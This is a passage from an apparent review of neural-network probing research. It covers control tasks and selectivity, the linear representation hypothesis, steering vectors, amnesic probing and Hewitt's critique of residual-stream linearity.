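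The remaining five properties were statistics about how often words, pairs and triples occur. Wang and colleagues again gave each type a fixed random label, but they put different types in the training and test sets. The control probe could not predict labels for types it had never seen, and it got a negative score because it did worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting that negative score from the real probe's score made selectivity higher than the real probe's score, so selectivity did not test for memorization on these properties.

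Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) left control tasks out of *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* because they trained and tested their probes on different words. They studied why language models fail at questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among three counts, yet linear probes could recover the counts from their internal vectors. Each word appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Datta and colleagues argue that a probe therefore could not succeed by remembering the counts for particular words, which is the problem control tasks address.

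The argument holds for whole words but is weaker for parts of words. Models split many words into several tokens, and in the whole-word test the probe received the vector of the last one. Different words can end in the same token. A probe that learned to associate the ending "-ing" with at least one "g" could beat chance on new words without finding a letter count in the vector. Datta and colleagues point out that each new word is a new combination of tokens, but a familiar ending can help even then. Their separate test on individual tokens avoids this problem because no token appears in both the training and test sets.

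In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) ran a control task, but on items that do not repeat. (This Liang is Zhenkai Liang, not Hewitt's co-author.) They trained probes to predict the answers to multiple-choice questions about images from the vectors of five variants of a vision-language model. For the control, they gave each question a fixed random answer from A to D. Because each question occurs only once, learning one random answer does not help a probe predict another, so even a probe with a large capacity to memorize should score near chance on new questions.

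Unlike Hewitt and Liang's random tags, the random answers also did not follow the frequencies of the real ones. Answer A was correct for 71 of the 191 questions, so always choosing it would score 37% on the real answers and an expected 25% on the random ones. Zhang and colleagues report a selectivity above 25 points for all five variants at the position where the model produces its answer. Up to 12 of those points could come from the uneven distribution of correct answers. In the weakest variant, the probe scored 48.7%, 11.5 points more than always choosing A would.

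### From word types to positions

A control task can test for shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed one for positions in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They inserted the model's internal vector from each step of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run produced the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. They trained linear probes to predict these labels on 25 tasks.

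Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. One gives every vector at a given position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions succeed.

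Each score in the table is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering vector above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance. All figures are averages over the 25 tasks.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Score with a fixed random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Score with labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |
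| Selectivity, fixed labels | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, shuffled labels | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The fixed labels follow Hewitt and Liang's design but are assigned to positions instead of word types. The shuffled labels show how well a probe can do from each position's success rate alone. They give the probe less to learn, so selectivity is higher. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes with shuffled labels, but with fixed labels it was slightly negative for one, Qwen's probe on a causal judgement task, which scored only 0.524 on real labels.

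Both controls support Mehrafarin and Konstas's claim that the probes detect more than position, but neither tests whether the probes recognise particular words or symbols. Chains of thought reuse many of the same expressions, and the vectors at some of these expressions may recover the answer more often than the vectors at others. A probe that learned this pattern would do well on the real labels and badly on both controls. Giving each distinct token a fixed random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for each word type, would test for this.

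Summaries of control tasks can easily omit the rule that every occurrence of a word must share the same random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. It lists control-task baselines first among six standards for probing research, but describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without mentioning this rule. A researcher who followed that description could draw a new label for each occurrence of a word, and selectivity would then measure little more than accuracy above chance.

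Barez and colleagues also recommend simple probes, comparisons with random representations, and Voita and Titov's description length. They treat these as complements to control tasks, so they have not replaced selectivity with a single alternative despite the disputes of 2020. Their recommendations do not show what researchers do in practice.

Citation counts would not show how widely researchers use the check either, because they give every citation the same weight. All five works cite Hewitt and Liang's paper, including the one that rejects control tasks for its purpose. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite it both for their controls and for the general advice to use simple probes. Hewitt's total across all publications also includes citations of work unrelated to probing.

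### Teaching

Hewitt taught probing in CS224N, Stanford's course on natural language processing with deep learning. In the 2020 lecture, *Analysis and Interpretability of Neural NLP*, he planned to spend 35 of 80 minutes on supervised methods for analysing representations. He used the structural probe as an extended example, going through the paper step by step over about fifty slides. He then spent one slide on the problem behind control tasks. Citing his paper with Liang, he warned that even simple classifiers are powerful and asked, "How do we know what a probing accuracy means?"

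Hewitt lectured on model analysis again in 2021 and 2023. By the 2023 lecture, *Model Analysis and Explanation*, he had cut his explanation of the structural probe to two slides. On a third slide, he presents the probe as a way to form hypotheses for later causal tests.

The 2023 lecture is also more definite about the limits of probing. Hewitt told students that a probe shows a property to be "accessible to your probe family", not that the model uses it. He cited Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes can learn random labels, and a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes found a property that the model's training had made useless. The 2021 study supports the warning more directly, because control tasks do not test whether a model uses what a probe finds.

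Hewitt also gave CS224N lectures on transformers, the type of network behind BERT and its successors, and on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. These lectures reached students who may never have trained a probe. They are evidence that he influenced the field by teaching its basic methods, apart from his probing papers.

Other instructors have also taught the probing papers. The slides for CS224u, Stanford's course on natural language understanding, cover control tasks and selectivity, so students learn the check along with the method. Course slides from the University of Maryland show how the structural probe's result can be overstated. A 2022 heading claims that BERT "knows the structure of syntax trees", whereas Hewitt wrote in his 2023 slides only that BERT makes this structure "easily accessible".

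## Linear representations and mechanistic interpretability

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. Many mechanistic interpretability tools depend on it. Hewitt's structural probe, which finds syntax with a single matrix, tests a different claim, though it can look like early evidence for the hypothesis.

### Reading, storage and use

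Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for at least three claims. If the property is whether a text is in English or French, the first claim is that a linear probe can read the language from the model's vectors. The second is that the model stores the language as a direction, so that switching a text from English to French shifts its vector by roughly the same amount each time. The third is that the model uses this direction, so that changing a vector along it changes what the model writes. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. For example, a probe may read a property that the rest of the network does not use.

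Hewitt and Manning made a fourth claim, that after one linear map, the squared distances between a sentence's word vectors match the distances between the words in its dependency tree. This doesn't require any direction in the mapped space to represent a concept, because rotating the space would change the directions but preserve every distance, and so every recovered tree. The clusters that Chi and colleagues found and the later polar probe are closer to the storage claim because they concern the direction of each grammatical relation.

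Hewitt and Manning also had a different reason for using a linear map. They wanted to keep the probe from learning to parse by itself, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The survey leaves the structural probe out of its main review, along with other early work that did not connect its findings to the hypothesis.

The linear representation hypothesis owes more to research on word vectors than to Hewitt's probing work. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the step from "king" to "queen" is close to the step from "man" to "woman", which suggests a shared direction for gender. However, Lee and colleagues report that one set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

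The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common after Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition* in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted 5 papers that had used it by the end of that year, some on unrelated subjects, and 612 by December 2025. In his 2023 talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation*, Veitch called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom". He had soon turned from trying to decide whether it was true to working out what it meant.

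### From reading to steering

Veitch's answer came in a paper with two colleagues. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, connected probing to steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal state to push its output towards a concept. By its last layer, a language model has turned the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). It also has a vector γ(y) for every word y that could come next. The probability of each word is

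P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

so the odds between two words depend only on the difference between their vectors:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences for "king" and "queen", "man" and "woman" and all similar pairs point in the same direction, that direction is a linear probe for gender. Its dot product with λ(x) gives the log-odds for any such pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

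A steering vector has to raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting other choices, such as "King" over "king". Suppose the reading direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capital letters. Adding (1, 0) to λ(x) raises both scores by 1, while adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the capitals score unchanged. The best vector for reading a concept is therefore not always the best one for steering it.

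Park and colleagues proved that the direction used to probe for a concept and the direction used to steer it coincide under a suitable definition of angle, which they call a causal inner product. This inner product places two concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as gender and capitalization can. They estimated it from the statistics of the model's word vectors and could then compute steering vectors from word pairs alone.

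They tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between matched words lined up much better than those between random words. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. When they steered the model towards "female" after the words "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

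These theorems apply only to the last layer, where the formula for P(y | x) holds. Most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Another objection applies to the geometric evidence, though not to the steering results. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that random concepts form the same shapes that a follow-up paper by Park's group had reported for real ones. Right angles between concepts are similarly weak evidence, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

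Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why probes and steering vectors are different objects at any layer. If a researcher doubles the first coordinate of every activation vector, a steering vector must also double its first coordinate to have the same effect, while a probe must halve its first weight to give the same reading. Measuring the angle between the two therefore requires choosing a geometry, which the linear representation hypothesis does not specify.

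Raw distances also depend on such choices, but the structural probe's result does not, because the probe learns its own matrix. If someone rescales the vectors, the probe can learn another matrix that undoes the change and gives the same distances.

### Storage without easy reading

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separated storage from reading mathematically. In their terms, a layer represents its features linearly if its vector is a weighted sum of directions:

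f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. Feature i is linearly accessible if some probe vector bᵢ recovers its strength, meaning bᵢ · f ≈ zᵢ. Any other active feature interferes with this estimate unless its direction is at right angles to bᵢ.

A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at once. If at most k of the m features are active, a non-linear decoder can recover them from a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons, up to a constant, and that a number proportional to k² log m is enough. The k² arises because interference from the k active features adds up, so each may contribute only about 1/k of the permitted error. The typical overlap between random directions is inversely proportional to the square root of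 the number of neurons, so cutting it by a factor of k takes about k² times as many neurons.

A model could therefore store features as directions that linear probes cannot read accurately, so a failed linear probe does not rule out linear storage. The bounds show what is possible but not how trained models arrange their features.

### Where the hypothesis stands

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. They credit the distinction to Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The strong version faces several counterexamples. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, and other models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add. The weak version is almost impossible to refute,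 because its defenders can reply that it never claimed to cover the feature in the counterexample.

Lee and colleagues recommend testing one feature at a time, in a specified model, layer and dataset. Results differ from feature to feature. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between subjects and objects that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

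A linear probe's accuracy can also depend on how the feature is defined. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on move sequences from the board game Othello to study whether a network that sees only moves represents the board internally. Nanda and colleagues later trained linear probes to read the state of each square from the model's internal vectors. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for black and white stones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my stone" and "your stone", defined by whose turn it was, reached 99% at the fourth layer.

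The labels "black" and "white" describe the same board as "mine" and "yours", but a probe that recovers a stone's colour from "mine" or "yours" also needs information about whose turn it is. A stone is black if it is mine and black is to move, or yours and white is to move. No linear function can compute the colour from these two facts alone. A researcher who used only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

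### Why selectivity cannot show use

The Othello probes, like the structural probe, show what information a researcher can decode from a model. Control tasks make these results more trustworthy, but they cannot show that the model uses the information. Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task, and researchers compute both from the same frozen vectors. Deleting every layer above those vectors would break the model but leave selectivity at the probed layer unchanged.

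In a causal intervention, the researcher changes a vector partway through the network, lets the remaining layers run, and observes whether the output changes. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by erasing a property. They train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses from the vectors, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. They then remove all the collected directions inside the running model and measure the change in its behaviour. They argued that a probe's ability to read a property is a poor guide to whether the model depends on it.

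Many researchers remove only the first probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed why this fails. Suppose a model stores a bit twice, as (0, 0) or (1, 1), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate disables that probe, but a new probe can read the second copy. Whether the model also fails depends on which copy it uses, so neither success nor failure shows whether it needs the bit.

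Jiang tested this on small Transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models (a newer alternative to Transformers). The models had to track whether a string of bits has an odd or even sum (parity), the result of a series of permutations, and the depth of nested brackets. After Jiang removed a probe's direction, new probes recovered the original accuracy. On the parity task, a Mamba model's probe scored 98.7% before the removal, and a new one scored 98.8% afterward.

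Jiang then used the repeated erasure method from amnesic probing and compared it with removing the same number of random directions. On the parity and permutation tasks, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was removed. With repeated erasure, they lost between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. They lost less than 4% when random directions were removed. The single-direction test had therefore understated how much the models depended on these representations.

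However, the erasures were often incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, the probes still scored above chance after the procedure had deleted its maximum of 100 directions, out of 128 dimensions. In one recurrent network, a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy after the erasure, although the network had lost almost all of its own accuracy. By Jiang's refitting test, that loss shows only that the network relied on the deleted directions, not what it would do if parity were truly unavailable.

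One Mamba run had the opposite result. Erasing 23 directions left probes close to chance at that layer, but the model still solved the parity task. It may have kept the information in a non-linear form, which this method cannot erase.

Jiang also found that a probe reads a property best at a different layer from the one where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on the bracket task, probe accuracy peaked at 98.8% at layer 11, but removing one direction did the most damage at layer 7, where it lowered performance by about 30 percentage points. Removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the property, so this result only compares how well a probe can read the property with how easily the model is disrupted. Still, it shows that a probe's best layer is not a reliable place to intervene.

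### What these papers take from Hewitt

Of the five works that this section relies on most, only the survey discusses Hewitt's probing papers in any detail.

| Work | Use of Hewitt's work | Main sources for its approach to linearity or probing |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Cite the structural probe among studies of geometry that they call "largely orthogonal" to their own | Word-vector analogies |
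| Garg and colleagues | None | Word vectors; Alain and Bengio's probes |
| Yao and colleagues | None | Word vectors; Alain and Bengio's probes |
| Lee and colleagues | Explain both 2019 papers as background on probing | Word vectors; Elhage and colleagues |
| Jiang | Lists the control-task paper but discusses only a 2020 paper on how recurrent networks handle nested structure | Amnesic probing; Alain and Bengio's probes |

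Lee and colleagues say that early studies such as the structural probe inspired later research on linear representations. They also cite White and colleagues' non-linear version of the probe as evidence that linear methods can miss structure. Jiang's random directions work much like a control task, since both provide a baseline for a score to exceed, but Jiang does not connect the two in the main text.

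### Hewitt on the residual stream

Hewitt has since criticised a common argument for linear methods. In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Some researchers infer from this that the stream is linear and that adding a steering vector to it should have predictable effects. In the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to.

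The vector at a late layer is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. If a researcher adds a vector v at an earlier layer, every layer in between receives a changed input and produces a different output, so the late vector is not just the old sum plus v. The layers in between contain non-linear functions, and attention also brings in information from other words.

The same intervention can have different effects from different starting points, even when the representation is a single number. Suppose the next layer adds max(0, h) to the current value h. Adding 1 to h before this layer raises the output by 1 if h starts at −1 (from −1 to 0), but by 2 if h starts at 1 (from 2 to 4).

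Hewitt adds that any neural network can be described with such a sum. In an ordinary network without a running sum, each layer's vector is still a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If the sum made Transformers linear in a useful sense, it would make every neural network linear in that sense too.

Hewitt makes an exception for the last layer, where the log-odds of the next word are linear in the model's vector. Park and colleagues' theorems cover this layer. He also accepts that steering works to some extent, and suggests that the running sum may make it easier for a model to learn functions that respond well to added vectors. But he objects to treating the architecture as a guarantee, and thinks researchers should judge steering by its results, such as whether it works better than prompting or further training.

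Recent results are mixed by that standard. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, starts from the observation that the same vector can succeed on one input and fail on the next. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the examples used to build the vector gave similar directions, and when the vector's direction separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. Braun concluded that steering fails where a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

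Even successful steering may not reveal how a model represents a concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the same model. The feature for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. Either the steering vectors do not contain the concepts, or the autoencoder's features do not identify them reliably.

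Hewitt says that the residual-stream note is not about the linear representation hypothesis, which he describes as an empirical claim that adding vectors can change high-level concepts. His homepage lists "Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis" under "New reads!".

### The case for linear methods

Defenders of linear methods can cite a long record of useful results. Lee and colleagues list linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places, across many models. Some of these results involve interventions as well as probes. When researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's output shifted to the topic of the bridge.

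There is also reason to expect models to favour linear formats. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron can pick out a linearly accessible feature in one step. Garg and colleagues showed that when few features are active at once, the number a layer can hold in this format grows exponentially with its number of neurons. They also proved that giving the probe a threshold and a standard activation function, like those of a real neuron, would not substantially increase that capacity.

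Some linear accounts can accommodate circular features. A circle lies in a plane, so a model can represent the days of the week in a two-dimensional linear subspace even though no single direction captures them. Yao and colleagues treat such subspaces as compatible with linearity, and the blog post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* presents recent work on curved representations as a generalization of a "highly successful" approach.

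Hewitt originally favored simple probes because they can do less of the task by themselves, and that reason holds whether or not models store concepts as directions.
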